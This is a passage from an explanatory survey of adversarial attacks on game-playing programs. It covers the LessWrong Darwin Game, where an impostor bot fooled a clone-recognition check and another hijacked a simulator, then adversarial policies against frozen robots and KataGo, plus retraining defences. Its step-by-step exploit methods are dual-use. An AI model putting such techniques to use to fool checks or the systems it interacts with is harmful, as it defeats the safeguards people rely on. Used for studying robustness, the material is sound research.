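The most elaborate of these contests took place on LessWrong in 2020. Its organiser, who uses the name lsusr, set out the rules in *The Darwin Game* (2020). Each of the 54 competing programs, or bots, started with 100 copies in a common pool, and the organiser's software paired the copies at random. On each turn, both copies in a pair chose a whole number from 0 to 5. If their numbers added up to 5 or less, each scored its own number, and otherwise neither scored. Two cooperative bots could therefore average 2.5 points each per turn by alternating which one played 2 and which played 3.

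A match lasted 100 turns. At the end of each round, a bot's share of all the points scored became its share of the pool for the next round. Copies of the same bot recognised each other automatically and scored 2.5 points per turn.

A bot could read its opponent's source code and knew which round it was playing. The rules prohibited tampering with the game software, but if one bot simulated another, the simulated bot could attack the simulator from inside the simulation. Any bot disabled this way would be disqualified, and lsusr would restart the tournament without it. lsusr told one questioner that entrants who simulated untrusted code did so at their own risk.

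Bots also had little time to compute their moves. The organiser promised not to disqualify any bot that could make 100 moves in 0.05 seconds on a particular laptop. An entrant called Taleuntum had planned to simulate opponents safely by running them in a separate process, but gave up after finding this far too slow.

### Passing as a clone

An entrant called Vanilla_cabs used the visible source code to organise an alliance. In an earlier version of the game, some players had agreed to cooperate with each other and attack everyone else, but one of them betrayed the group. To prevent another betrayal, Vanilla_cabs planned for all members to submit CloneBot, a program that checked whether its opponent was also a CloneBot. The check was Tennenholtz's comparison of texts, except that it ignored the contents of one section. This section held each member's own code, which would take over in round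 90, when the alliance ended.

The clones used the differences between these sections to decide who would play 3 first, so they could alternate perfectly from the first turn. Against outsiders, they became gradually more aggressive between rounds 10 and 60. Of the ten players who agreed to take part, eight submitted clones, one submitted nothing, and one, under the name Multicore, submitted an impostor called EarlyBirdMimicBot.

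Vanilla_cabs had expected betrayal and had deliberately left a weakness in an early version of the code to see who would report it. Only one of the three members who saw that version did. The other two, Taleuntum and philh, later admitted that they had noticed the weakness and kept quiet because they hoped to use it.

Multicore found a different weakness in the final version after more than eight hours of work, which included reading part of the source code of Python, the language the bots were written in. Before comparing two programs, the clones' check split each one into lines, using a function that treated a certain rare character as the end of a line, though Python itself did not. Multicore put this character into a comment, which is text that Python ignores when it runs a program. The check therefore split the comment into the remaining lines of the standard clone program, while Python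 skipped the whole comment and ran Multicore's own code.

The clones therefore cooperated with EarlyBirdMimicBot in every match, while EarlyBirdMimicBot could also cooperate with outsiders. The clones and the outsiders reduced each other's scores during the middle of the game. This is a fairly pure implementation attack, since a check that split lines the way Python does would have exposed the impostor. The clones also could not learn from what happened, because the impostor followed the alliance's pattern of play against them.

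### Replacing the opponent's move

The other notable attack targeted a simulator. Soon after the game was announced, Zack M. Davis published AbstractSpyTreeBot, which predicted its opponent's move by running the opponent's code inside its own process. An entrant called Measure, who disapproved of the alliance and hadn't joined it, studied the published code and wrote MeasureBot to exploit it.

According to *The Darwin Game*, MeasureBot checked which program had started it. If an opponent was running it in a simulation, MeasureBot replaced the opponent's function for choosing moves with one that always returned 0. MeasureBot could then play 5 every turn and win close to 500 points in a match, about twice what cooperation would have earned. The attack worked when Measure tested it before the tournament.

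MeasureBot earned more points by taking over AbstractSpyTreeBot's moves than it would have by crashing it. A crash would have removed a competitor but earned no points, because the tournament would have restarted without AbstractSpyTreeBot. The takeover kept AbstractSpyTreeBot in the game and made it play as badly as possible. The scoring rule in the 2013 tournament had discouraged entrants from making their opponents fail, but neither that rule nor disqualification applies to an attack that leaves the opponent returning legal moves.

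Several entrants avoided or restricted simulation for fear of this kind of attack. EarlyBirdMimicBot ran an opponent's code only if the text contained no more than two opening parentheses, which left little room for anything dangerous. This rule was so strict that the bot simulated only the simple helpers that two other people had submitted at Multicore's request. Taleuntum falsely claimed within the alliance to have submitted a program that crashed simulators, and another participant later said that they might have submitted a simulator if they hadn't believed the claim. Philh's clone did contain code to crash simulators, but it was meant to run only after round 90.

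### What decided the Darwin Game

lsusr's first published results were wrong because the game software had several bugs. In those results, the clones made up more than half of the pool by round 10, and the alliance went on to win. A second run mistakenly left out AbstractSpyTreeBot, MeasureBot's intended victim, but it is useful for comparison because it shows how MeasureBot did without that opponent. The official results, in the concluding post of *The Darwin Game*, came from a third run.

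| Bot | Official run | Run without AbstractSpyTreeBot |
|---|---|---|
| AbstractSpyTreeBot | Died in round 26 | Absent |
| The eight clones | Died in rounds 43–49 | Died in rounds 42–60 |
| MeasureBot | Died in round 436 | Alive in round 500 |
| BendBot | Died in round 579 | Alive in round 500 |
| CooperateBot, by Insub | Died in round 1,208 | Died in round 254 |
| EarlyBirdMimicBot | Only survivor | Alive in round 500 |

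MeasureBot led the official run for the first 20 rounds, but its attack on AbstractSpyTreeBot probably contributed little to that lead. MeasureBot also rose to the top in the first two rounds of the other run, which did not include AbstractSpyTreeBot. Measure estimated that the attack gave only a small boost early on, since the two bots rarely met. AbstractSpyTreeBot made up about one fifty-fourth of the original pool, so an extra 250 points from each meeting would have raised MeasureBot's average by less than 5 points per match. MeasureBot was also good at exploiting the very simple bots that lsusr had added to the pool, which probably mattered more. It did worse overall in the run that included AbstractSpyTreeBot, although one run of each kind is too few to conclude that the attack did any harm.

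The case that EarlyBirdMimicBot won because of its attack is stronger. It took the lead between rounds 21 and 40 of the official run, while the clones were becoming more aggressive towards everyone else, and it also overtook MeasureBot in the other run. In a comment on *The Darwin Game*, a participant attributed this to the clones and the outsiders wearing each other down while both kept cooperating with EarlyBirdMimicBot. However, nobody ran the tournament without EarlyBirdMimicBot's disguise, and Multicore thought a good part of the bot's advantage also came from giving way to stubborn attackers in the early rounds.

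Once a bot had a clear lead, the rules helped it stay ahead. Suppose only two bots remain, and they cooperate with each other except for two wasted turns at the start of each match. Each then averages 2.45 points per turn against the other and 2.5 against its own copies. A bot with 60% of the pool averages

$$0.6 \times 2.5 + 0.4 \times 2.45 = 2.48,$$

while the other averages 2.47. The ratio of their shares grows by only about 0.4% per round, but it keeps growing until the smaller bot dies out. This helps explain why EarlyBirdMimicBot took the lead by round 40 but didn't eliminate its last rival until round 1,208.

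That last rival was Insub's CooperateBot, which followed a rule of a few lines and never read anyone's code. If the previous two moves added up to 5, it copied its opponent's last move. Otherwise, it chose between two moves at random. It outlasted both AbstractSpyTreeBot and MeasureBot, so a program could do well without reading or attacking others.

People designed nearly all the attacks in these contests, usually after studying the code they wanted to exploit, and long before they could have given that code to a language model. The Darwin Game changed the number of copies of each bot from round to round, but never the bots themselves. The contests are therefore good evidence of what a program can access when it shares a process with its opponent, and of how selection can favour an attack that already exists. They are much weaker evidence of whether training would discover such attacks without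 a person looking for them.

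## Opponents trained to confuse a fixed neural network

A training algorithm can find an attack without human help if it can play the same opponent often enough. The clearest demonstrations target neural networks. Researchers freeze a trained network so it stops learning, then train a new agent solely to beat it. They call the frozen network the victim, and they call the new agent's policy an adversarial policy if it wins by provoking the victim's mistakes through ordinary legal actions.

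Most earlier attacks on game-playing networks changed the victim's input directly, for example by adding faint noise to images. Gleave and colleagues pointed out that real attackers can rarely do this. A driver can cut in front of a self-driving car but can't edit its camera images. The researchers wanted to know whether an attacker could do similar damage just by choosing how to act.

### Treating the victim as part of the environment

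In a two-player game, what happens next depends on the current state $s$, the attacker's action $a_\alpha$ and the victim's action $a_\nu$. The transition function $T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)$ gives the probability of each possible next state. If the victim's policy $\pi_\nu$ never changes, its action can be absorbed into a new transition function that depends only on the attacker:

$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \quad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s).$$

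The second part means that the victim's action is a random draw from its policy in state $s$. If the victim would step left 80% of the time in some position, the attacker's environment includes an 80% chance of that step.

Freezing the victim reduces the attacker's task to a one-player learning problem. Standard training methods work because the victim's strategy stays fixed, whereas in self-play each player's best strategy keeps changing as the other player learns. Timbers and colleagues used the same reduction to estimate exploitability.

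Gleave and colleagues let the attacker play unlimited games against the victim and observe the victim's actions, but not its weights or internal activity. $T_\alpha$ was therefore unknown, even if the game's physics were known perfectly, so the attacker had to learn by trial and error. They considered a frozen victim realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually test a model and then freeze it, so that further training can't introduce new faults.

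Some of their victims also had a memory of earlier moments in the match. The reduction still holds for these victims if the state includes the victim's memory, but the attacker can't see that part of the state.

### Robots that win lying down

The experiments used four games between simulated robots, with victims that other researchers had trained and released. In "You Shall Not Pass", a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. "Kick and Defend" is a soccer penalty shootout. In the two Sumo games, one for humanoids and one for four-legged "ants", a robot wins by staying upright after its opponent has fallen. Each robot receives the position, velocity and contact forces of its own joints and the position of its opponent's joints.

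The victims had trained in pairs by self-play for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps, playing against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents. Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. It received a reward only at the end of each match, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. Gleave and colleagues trained five adversaries against each victim and tested the best one in 1,000 matches.

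In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary played the blocker and won 86% of matches, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. It never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. The adversary in Kick and Defend never stood up either, and it beat most of its victims.

The results in Sumo were weaker. A humanoid that falls over loses immediately, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it, but the adversary won only 62% and 45% of matches against the other two, less often than the best ordinary opponents did. The adversaries did poorly in the ant version.

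### Why the runner falls

The runner had presumably never met an opponent that lay on the ground, but unfamiliarity isn't enough to explain its falls. Gleave and colleagues tested this explanation with one opponent that moved at random and one that exerted no force. Both won less than 1% of matches in You Shall Not Pass and in Sumo. In Kick and Defend, however, they won as often as 30 to 50% of the time, so the adversaries' success there is less impressive.

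They also tested a "masked" runner, which used the same network but received a fixed, typical starting position instead of the blocker's real position. The table gives the percentage of matches that the blocker won.

| Blocker | Against the normal runner | Against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47 | 78 |
| Adversary | 86 | 1 |

A runner that cannot see its opponent does worse against a normal blocker but is almost completely protected from the adversary. The adversary therefore wins because of what the runner sees, rather than by physically getting in the way. This result also easily passes the test for an implementation attack, because the adversary fails against a differently built player even though that player is weaker against normal opponents.

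The table also shows that no single ranking describes these players, since the normal runner is better against one blocker and far worse against the other. In a transitive game, players can be ranked so that the higher-ranked one reliably does better, and sumo wrestling between people seems to be roughly like this. Self-play can go wrong in games that aren't transitive, because beating the latest opponent doesn't guarantee progress against all the others. An ideal decision-maker would never do worse for having more information, since it could ignore whatever didn't help, but the runner's network had not learned to ignore the blocker's strange posture.

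Gleave and colleagues then built a statistical model of each victim network's activity during matches against a normal opponent, and used it to calculate how likely the network's activity was against other opponents. The adversary produced the least likely activity. The randomly moving opponent produced activity that was only slightly more likely, yet in most of the games it almost never won. Unusual activity may therefore explain part of the adversary's success, but not all of it.

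They also suspected that a victim is easier to attack when the adversary controls more of the victim's input. A humanoid adversary's joint positions add 24 numbers to that input and an ant's add only 15, which is consistent with the weaker results in Sumo Ants. But a four-legged robot may also be harder to knock over, which could explain those results too.

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, changed the input more directly. In their version of the game Simple Push, two agents move around a plane with two landmarks, and only one agent knows which landmark is the target. The usual attack didn't find an adversarial policy. They then let the agents send each other symbols from a fixed set, one at a time. The symbols had no effect on the score or the rest of the game, so a perfect player would have ignored them. With this change, the attack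 succeeded with sets of 50 or 100 symbols but failed with a set of 10. This is better evidence that extra input creates weaknesses, although larger sets also made training less stable, which could have left the victims weaker in other ways.

### Retraining and attacking again

The obvious defence is to retrain the victim against its adversary. When Gleave and colleagues did this with the runner, the adversary's win rate fell from 86% to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against a normal blocker. Retraining against a random mixture of the two blockers worked better, giving similar protection from the adversary while the normal blocker's win rate rose only to 57%.

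They then froze both retrained runners and repeated the search. It found new adversaries that won at least as often as the first one had and also beat the original runner. Retraining had protected the runners only against the adversary used in retraining.

The new adversaries lay flat on the ground and tripped the runner, whereas the first adversary had won without contact. Tripping is much closer to ordinary blocking, so the retraining may have removed the stranger weakness and left a more conventional one. Gleave and colleagues took this as a sign that repeated retraining might protect against a wider range of adversaries.

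*Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) developed a stronger attack and reported that victims retrained against it became more resistant. But Czempin and Gleave point out that it didn't test the retrained victims against a new attack aimed at them. A defence that works against every known adversary can still fail when someone searches for a new one.

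*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) describes a similar exchange, in which attackers and defenders of a simulated humanoid took turns revising their programs. The attacks falsified sensor readings and commands, so they were not adversarial policies. Each fix stopped particular failures, and later attacks worked around the fixes. The robot reached its goal in all 16 test runs without an attack, but in only 25 of 120 runs with both sides active.

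### Whether the victims were simply weak

These victims were among the best available for their games and beat a range of ordinary opponents, even though a person would hardly lose by falling over at the sight of someone lying down. Later attacks on Go programs showed that even superhuman players can have such weaknesses. Wang and colleagues caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. They also found that attacks won less often and needed more computation against programs that search ahead before moving.

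Part of the disagreement is about what "strong" means. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls its agent for an online strategy game superhuman because of its results on the public ladder. The agent came first in all ten weekly standings that overlapped with its deployment, and in every rating that its developers recalculated from 173,776 ranked games. These results are good evidence that the agent is strong against the opponents it faced, but they don't measure its worst case, because people on a ladder rarely play millions of games to find one opponent's weakness.

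Victims also differ in how hard they are to beat, even when trained by the same method. Czempin and Gleave trained agents by self-play for 25 million steps in Laser Tag, a game in which two players on a grid score by hitting each other with a beam. Their adversaries needed a little under 15 million steps on average to outperform the victims, or almost 60% of the victim's training, compared with less than 3% for the robots. Some victims were easy to exploit and others were hard, although they differed only in the random numbers used in training.

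A failed attack doesn't prove that a victim is safe, since a better attacker might succeed. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) gives an example from Diplomacy, a board game about alliances and conquest. Two of the paper's new agents were less exploitable than a network trained to imitate people when the attacker was simple and had little information about the victim, but their advantage was less clear against the best attackers the researchers could find.

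If an attack makes the victim do worse than it did against its training partner, the victim and that partner were not in a Nash equilibrium. The robots were therefore weak in the worst case, however well they did on average. People were surprised by how little training it took to show this.

### Bystanders, drivers and less obvious attacks

In later experiments, the adversary didn't need to take part in the victim's task. In *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lim and Soh (2022) trained five robots to carry two boxes to a cart while a simulated person wandered on the other side of a road. Neither the robots nor the person could cross, so the person's position was irrelevant to the task. Lim and Soh then trained the person to reduce the robots' reward. The person learned to loiter near the edge of the map, and some robots stopped moving for the rest of the episode. The average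 reward fell by up to 126%, to below zero.

The robots received only a few exact coordinates, so an adversary doesn't always need to control a large share of the input. Some adversaries also worked on robots they hadn't trained against, and occasionally did better than the adversaries trained for those robots.

In this case, unfamiliarity is a much more plausible explanation. During the original training, the person had taken random single steps. When Lim and Soh trained the robots with a person who walked in one direction for 5 to 15 steps at a time, and so covered more of the available space, the attacks lost nearly all their effect. This training may not work as well for robots in more complicated settings, where no training partner can encounter every situation.

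In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Peng, Zheng and colleagues extended the idea to larger groups. They added neutral agents to battles in the strategy game StarCraft II and trained them to make one side fail. On four maps, this reduced the victims' win rates from 95–100% to 10% or less. In a driving simulator, neutral cars cut the success rate from 100% to 12% on a highway and from 72% to 28% at an intersection.

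These numbers are harder to interpret than the results with the masked runner. The neutral agents earned rewards for damaging or delaying the victims, which they could do by confusing a network or just by getting in the way. Driving adds another problem, because even a perfect driver can't avoid every car that tries to hit it. Gleave and colleagues avoided this problem by studying only games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Czempin and Gleave describe an earlier study that allowed adversarial cars to cause only preventable collisions and found that the driving networks were still vulnerable.

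The same kind of search can vary the situation instead of the opponent. The thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes a method that looks for positions in simulated football where a strong agent called TiZero does much worse than another policy would. It divides the field into 160 squares and keeps the most damaging position it finds for each combination of ball location and comparison policy. This produces a map of the agent's weaknesses, whereas a single adversary usually reveals one or two.

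An adversary can also succeed while behaving less strangely than the robot on the ground. In *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) let the attacker control its agent for only a fraction $\epsilon$ of the time steps, chosen at random, and the agent's normal policy acted the rest of the time. In simulated sumo, an attack with $\epsilon = 0.2$ succeeded as often as one with full control, and the match looked much more normal. A detector that looks for odd behaviour would probably miss many of these attacks.

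Liu and colleagues also proved that partial control can change the victim's expected total reward by at most

$$\frac{2\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where each reward is between 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ is the factor by which rewards lose weight with each step. With a typical $\gamma$ of 0.99, the total reward can't exceed 100 anyway, so the limit is informative only if $\epsilon$ is below 0.005. They acknowledge that it may be far from the real effect.

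Attackers that learn from one fixed opponent still tend to specialise. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that even language models trained to attack other language models succeeded mainly against the model they had practised on.

### Defences with a guarantee

Two research groups have tried to replace the cycle of attack and retraining with a method that provably ends. The cycle can continue forever in matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails. The victim wins a penny if the coins match and loses one if they don't. If the victim always shows heads, the attacker learns to show tails. The retrained victim switches to tails, the next attacker switches to heads, and so on, with each retrained victim losing every round to the next attacker.

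Liu and colleagues solve this by making the victim learn much more slowly than the attacker. Suppose the victim shows heads with probability $p = 0.8$. The attacker always shows tails, and the victim loses $2p - 1 = 0.6$ pennies per round on average. The victim changes $p$ by only 0.02 before the attacker adapts again, so $p$ moves towards 0.5 and then stays within 0.02 of it, where no attacker can win more than 0.04 pennies per round on average. This improves the victim's worst case, whereas ordinary retraining only improved its result against the last attacker.

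Liu and colleagues prove that this method can bring the victim's exploitability, averaged over training, as close as desired to the lowest possible value, in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the game. But the proof assumes that the policy is a table with a separate probability for every action in every state. A neural network isn't such a table, and a simulated robot has infinitely many states. For robots, the evidence is experimental. In simulated sumo, victims trained this way were harder to exploit than victims trained by self-play or with both sides learning at the same speed.

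Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PATROL*, take a different route to the same goal. They train several policies for each player and repeatedly update each one against the strongest opponent in the group. Their theorem states that the resulting pair of policies, $\pi^1_*$ and $\pi^2_*$, approaches a Nash equilibrium. For the first player's expected reward $V^1$, this means that every possible attacker $\pi^2$ satisfies

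$$V^1(\pi^1_*, \pi^2) \geq V^1(\pi^1_*, \pi^2_*) - \varepsilon,$$

with an error $\varepsilon$ that shrinks as training continues. No attacker can do much better than the opponent the player trained with.

This guarantee is limited because it doesn't ensure any particular win rate. In You Shall Not Pass, one of the two players trained with PATROL won only 24% of matches against the other, so even a perfect guarantee couldn't ensure that player a win rate above 24%. The theorem also describes what happens as training continues indefinitely, so it doesn't guarantee how any particular finished network will perform. Guo and colleagues add that the theorem doesn't cover games in which players take turns, such as Go and poker.

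Their experiments are still encouraging. They ran new attacks against the finished players in four robot games, a version of Pong, and StarCraft II. One attack rewarded the adversary for changing the victim's actions as much as possible. On average, the attacks did no better against PATROL's players than the opponents those players had trained with, but they did better than the training opponents against players trained by self-play. PATROL's advantage was unclear in Sumo Ants, where adversaries had never been very successful.

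Peng and colleagues later tested PATROL on a small StarCraft II map. The victim won 98% of matches without an attack and 82% with one. When they changed the number of adversaries and retrained them, the victim won only 38%. PATROL's protection depended on the theorem's assumption of two players with opposite interests, so this result doesn't contradict the theorem. But an attacker in a more open setting could break that assumption just by adding another agent.

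Another certified defence did worse because it addressed a different threat. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains agents to keep a guaranteed level of reward when noise disturbs their observations. In Peng and colleagues' test on the same map, an agent with this defence won every match without an attack but only 6% of matches against adversaries. The guarantee covers only limited changes to the input, so it offers little protection from an opponent that can move and change the input as much as the game allows.

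## Weaknesses found in superhuman Go programs

The simulated robots may have failed because they were poor players, so Wang and colleagues attacked a much stronger one, KataGo, an open-source Go program that David Wu published in 2019. Their main target was its strongest well-tested network from June 2022, which they expected to be unusually hard to exploit. Timbers and colleagues, working at the same time, beat a copy of DeepMind's program AlphaZero in 65% of Go games. The copy's exact strength was unknown, and Wang and colleagues' estimates ranged from the world's top 300 players to roughly the level of the best.

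In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Adjacent stones of the same colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group. The game ends when both players pass in a row, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network gives each possible move a probability, which is higher for moves that look good, and estimates who will win. The search then builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. At each of its own turns in the tree, it follows the move $c$ with the highest value of

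$$\bar{V}(c) + \alpha \, p(c) \, \frac{\sqrt{N-1}}{1+n(c)}.$$

Here $\bar{V}(c)$ is the average of the network's estimates for the positions examined after $c$, and $p(c)$ is the probability the network gave to $c$. $N$ is the number of positions examined from this point, including the current one, $n(c)$ is the number of those that follow $c$, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first term is larger for moves that have turned out well so far, and the second is larger for moves to which the network gave a high probability but which the search has hardly examined.

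Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $N$ is 101. Move A has an average value of 0.6, a probability of 0.5 and 80 positions already examined, so its total is $0.6 + 0.5 \times 10/81$, or about 0.66. Move B has an average value of 0.5, a probability of 0.3 and only 15 positions examined, so its total is $0.5 + 0.3 \times 10/16$, or about 0.69. The search therefore examines B next, even though A seems better.

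Each trip down the search tree is a visit, and after a set number of visits KataGo usually plays the move it has examined most. With one visit, it plays directly from the network without searching. Wang and colleagues estimated that the June 2022 network played like a weak professional with one visit and became stronger than any human once it had more than 128. With 512 visits, its estimated rating was over 600 points above that of the top human player, which corresponds to winning about 97% of games. These estimates are rough because they were made by linking results against several other programs, but most of the important tests used 4,096 visits or more.

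### Training an adversary against KataGo

Wang and colleagues kept KataGo fixed and trained a new, much smaller network in games against it. The new network started from random weights and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but didn't use its weights directly.

The adversary also searched ahead, using a modified version of the usual method. In self-play, a program can use its own network to predict the opponent's replies, but an adversary that did this would predict beginner-level replies from KataGo. The new search instead drew KataGo's moves from KataGo's own network. This models KataGo perfectly when it plays without search and underestimates its strength otherwise. A more accurate version simulated KataGo's whole search for each of these moves, but that multiplied the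 computation required by the number of visits KataGo used.

The adversary would have learned very little from losing every game, so it first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a later one whenever it won more than half its games. For the most successful adversary, the researchers then raised the June 2022 network's search in steps from one visit to 131,072. Training that adversary took the equivalent of about 2,223 days on a single V100 graphics processor, which they estimated was 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) recalculated KataGo's training compute in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* and arrived at 10%.

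### The passing attack

The first successful adversary, published in November 2022, secured one corner, scattered a few stones across the rest of the board and let KataGo take everything else. KataGo, which was playing without search, then passed. The adversary passed too, which ended the game with the adversary ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games after training for 20 days of computing, 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo.

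The matches used Tromp–Taylor rules, a simple rule set for computer Go that gives a player an empty area only if no enemy stones border it. The adversary's stray stones therefore kept most of KataGo's territory from counting. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network predicted after its last move that it would win by about 134 points on average, but it lost by 86 one move later.

People score these positions differently. After both players pass, they agree on which stones could not have escaped capture and remove them before counting. KataGo would have won easily under this convention, and some people suggested that it passed because it had learned to play like a human. Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo had trained on Tromp–Taylor rules at least as often as on any others, that its network receives the rules as an input, and that they had switched off its options for human-style play.

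One attack beat KataGo under rules it should have known. The attack is weak evidence about KataGo's skill at Go, because the network's only serious mistake was to stop playing too soon, and a small search of 32 visits was enough to prevent the losses.

A simple patch also defeated the passing adversary, which then lost all 1,600 test games. The patch stopped KataGo from passing until its only remaining legal moves were inside territory it could not lose. But this created a new weakness in standoffs called seki, where whichever player moves first loses stones, so the right choice is to pass. The patched program had to move, and another adversary learned to set up these standoffs.

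### Capturing a ring of stones

Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the patched program and found a much more serious weakness. The new adversary places a small group that looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that join up into a ring. The adversary then gradually surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo could save the ring, for example by capturing the stones inside it, but it usually does nothing until the ring is lost, which loses it the game. Wang and colleagues call this the cyclic attack.

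A Go expert on the team analysed one game in detail. With 1,600 visits, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. The adversary began the inner group at move 20 and started to surround KataGo's ring of stones at move 74. KataGo could have saved the ring at any time before move 189, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might have found. In games like this, KataGo's estimated chance of winning often stayed above 99% until one move before the capture.

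The scoring objection doesn't apply to this attack because the adversary captures the ring during play, so agreeing on dead stones afterwards would not bring it back. The attack also doesn't depend on the patch, since the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original June 2022 network with 4,096 visits.

More search helped KataGo but did not remove the weakness. With 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Wang and colleagues also examined ten positions from games against an earlier version of the adversary, in which KataGo had missed its last chance to win with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But in five positions from games it had lost with a million visits, KataGo chose a losing move every time, even with a billion visits.

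This is partly because the adversary had learned to set its traps further ahead. KataGo's last chance to avoid the capture came an average of 6.4 moves beforehand when it used 1,600 visits, and 8.4 moves beforehand when it used 10 million. Each extra move multiplies the number of continuations to consider, so an attacker can cancel out a large increase in search with a slightly longer trap.

### Beginners who beat the adversary, and people who copied it

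The adversary is a weak player. A researcher on the team who was new to Go beat it with each colour, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. It played more than 2,300 games against the public on the KGS Go server, where it ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's level. KataGo beats novices, novices beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo, which is the cycle Wang and colleagues were looking for.

Without further training, the adversary also won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, two other programs playing at what Wang and colleagues considered superhuman strength. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs, and the adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves, so its predictions were often wrong.

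People were better at transferring the attack. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on KGS, which was a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits, and won after giving the KGS bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

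By July 2023, other players had used the method against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt. Since people could learn the attack as a general plan, it can't depend on an exact sequence of moves that beats one network. But these programs probably learned in similar ways, so their shared weakness doesn't show that every way of building a Go program would produce it.

### Repairing KataGo and breaking it again

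Wu had already fixed several of KataGo's weaknesses by hand. He had added code that gives the network the number of liberties a group has and whether a ladder, a long chase across the board, will succeed. He had also added positions from a notoriously complicated opening to the training games. In December 2022, he spent hours preparing similar training positions for rings, and KataGo began about 0.08% of its self-play games from them.

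By May 2023, the original adversary couldn't win any of 400 games against KataGo with 1,600 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained it for another 1,155 days of computing, it won 47% of games against the repaired network with 4,096 visits. It still captured rings, but in one sample game the ring was in the middle of one side instead of in a corner.

Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. The table gives the compute used to train each adversary, including the training of any earlier adversary it started from, as a percentage of the compute used to train the victim.

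| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits | Adversary's wins (%) | Adversary's cost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97 | 10 |
| KataGo, May 2023, hand-picked positions | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47 | 13 |
| KataGo, December 2023, hand-picked positions | Gift attack | 512 | 91 | 6 |
| KataGo, December 2023, hand-picked positions | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65 | 13 |
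| KataGo, May 2024, hand-picked positions | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75 | 9 |
| KataGo, May 2024, hand-picked positions | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56 | 9 |
| Nine rounds of retraining, January 2024 | Ninth adversary | 4,096 | 59 | 26 |
| Nine rounds of retraining, January 2024 | New ring attack | 512 | 81 | 5 |
| Vision transformer, January 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78 | 467 |

The gift attack differs from all the others. Tseng and colleagues found it by starting from an early version of the original adversary, which had not yet learned to capture rings. According to *Beyond the Board* (2024), an account of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI, KataGo gives up two stones for no good reason, and the adversary captures them. KataGo then tries to recapture, but the superko rule forbids this because it would repeat an earlier board position. The adversary can then rescue a large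 group that had seemed dead.

KataGo's network receives an input that marks the moves superko forbids, and the gift would have been pointless even without that rule. Tseng and colleagues estimated that this network was superhuman with 64 visits, so losing 91% of games with 512 is a serious failure. But this weakness is much narrower than the one involving rings, because the attack quickly stopped working above about 1,000 visits and won no games against the June 2022 network or the transformer, even when they used only four visits.

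In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the gift attack's win rate against KataGo at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to zero, and the ring attack's win rate against KataGo at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then took the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained it for another 293 days of computing. It learned to make KataGo form a larger, longer ring and won 75% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

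### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The second defence replaced hand-picked positions with games against the adversary. Starting from the June 2022 network, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo until it stopped improving against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the new KataGo, and repeated this nine times. KataGo played the current adversary in 18% of its training games. The rest were ordinary self-play, which preserved its general skill. The final version was 107 rating points weaker than the original but still far better than any human.

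Each new version learned to beat the latest adversary in more than 95% of games with 256 visits and kept beating the earlier ones. But the ninth adversary, which trained longer than most, still won 59% of games with 4,096 visits and 42% with 65,536. Its ring contained only a very small group. Tseng and colleagues observed that a person who could deal with one of these rings could almost certainly deal with all of them, whereas KataGo had to learn each variation.

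They also trained two new adversaries without using the intermediate versions of KataGo. Both found ring attacks that won most games with 512 visits, but only 4 to 5% with 4,096. The defence therefore made it harder to find an attack that works against a deep search, but it didn't remove such attacks, because the ninth adversary had one.

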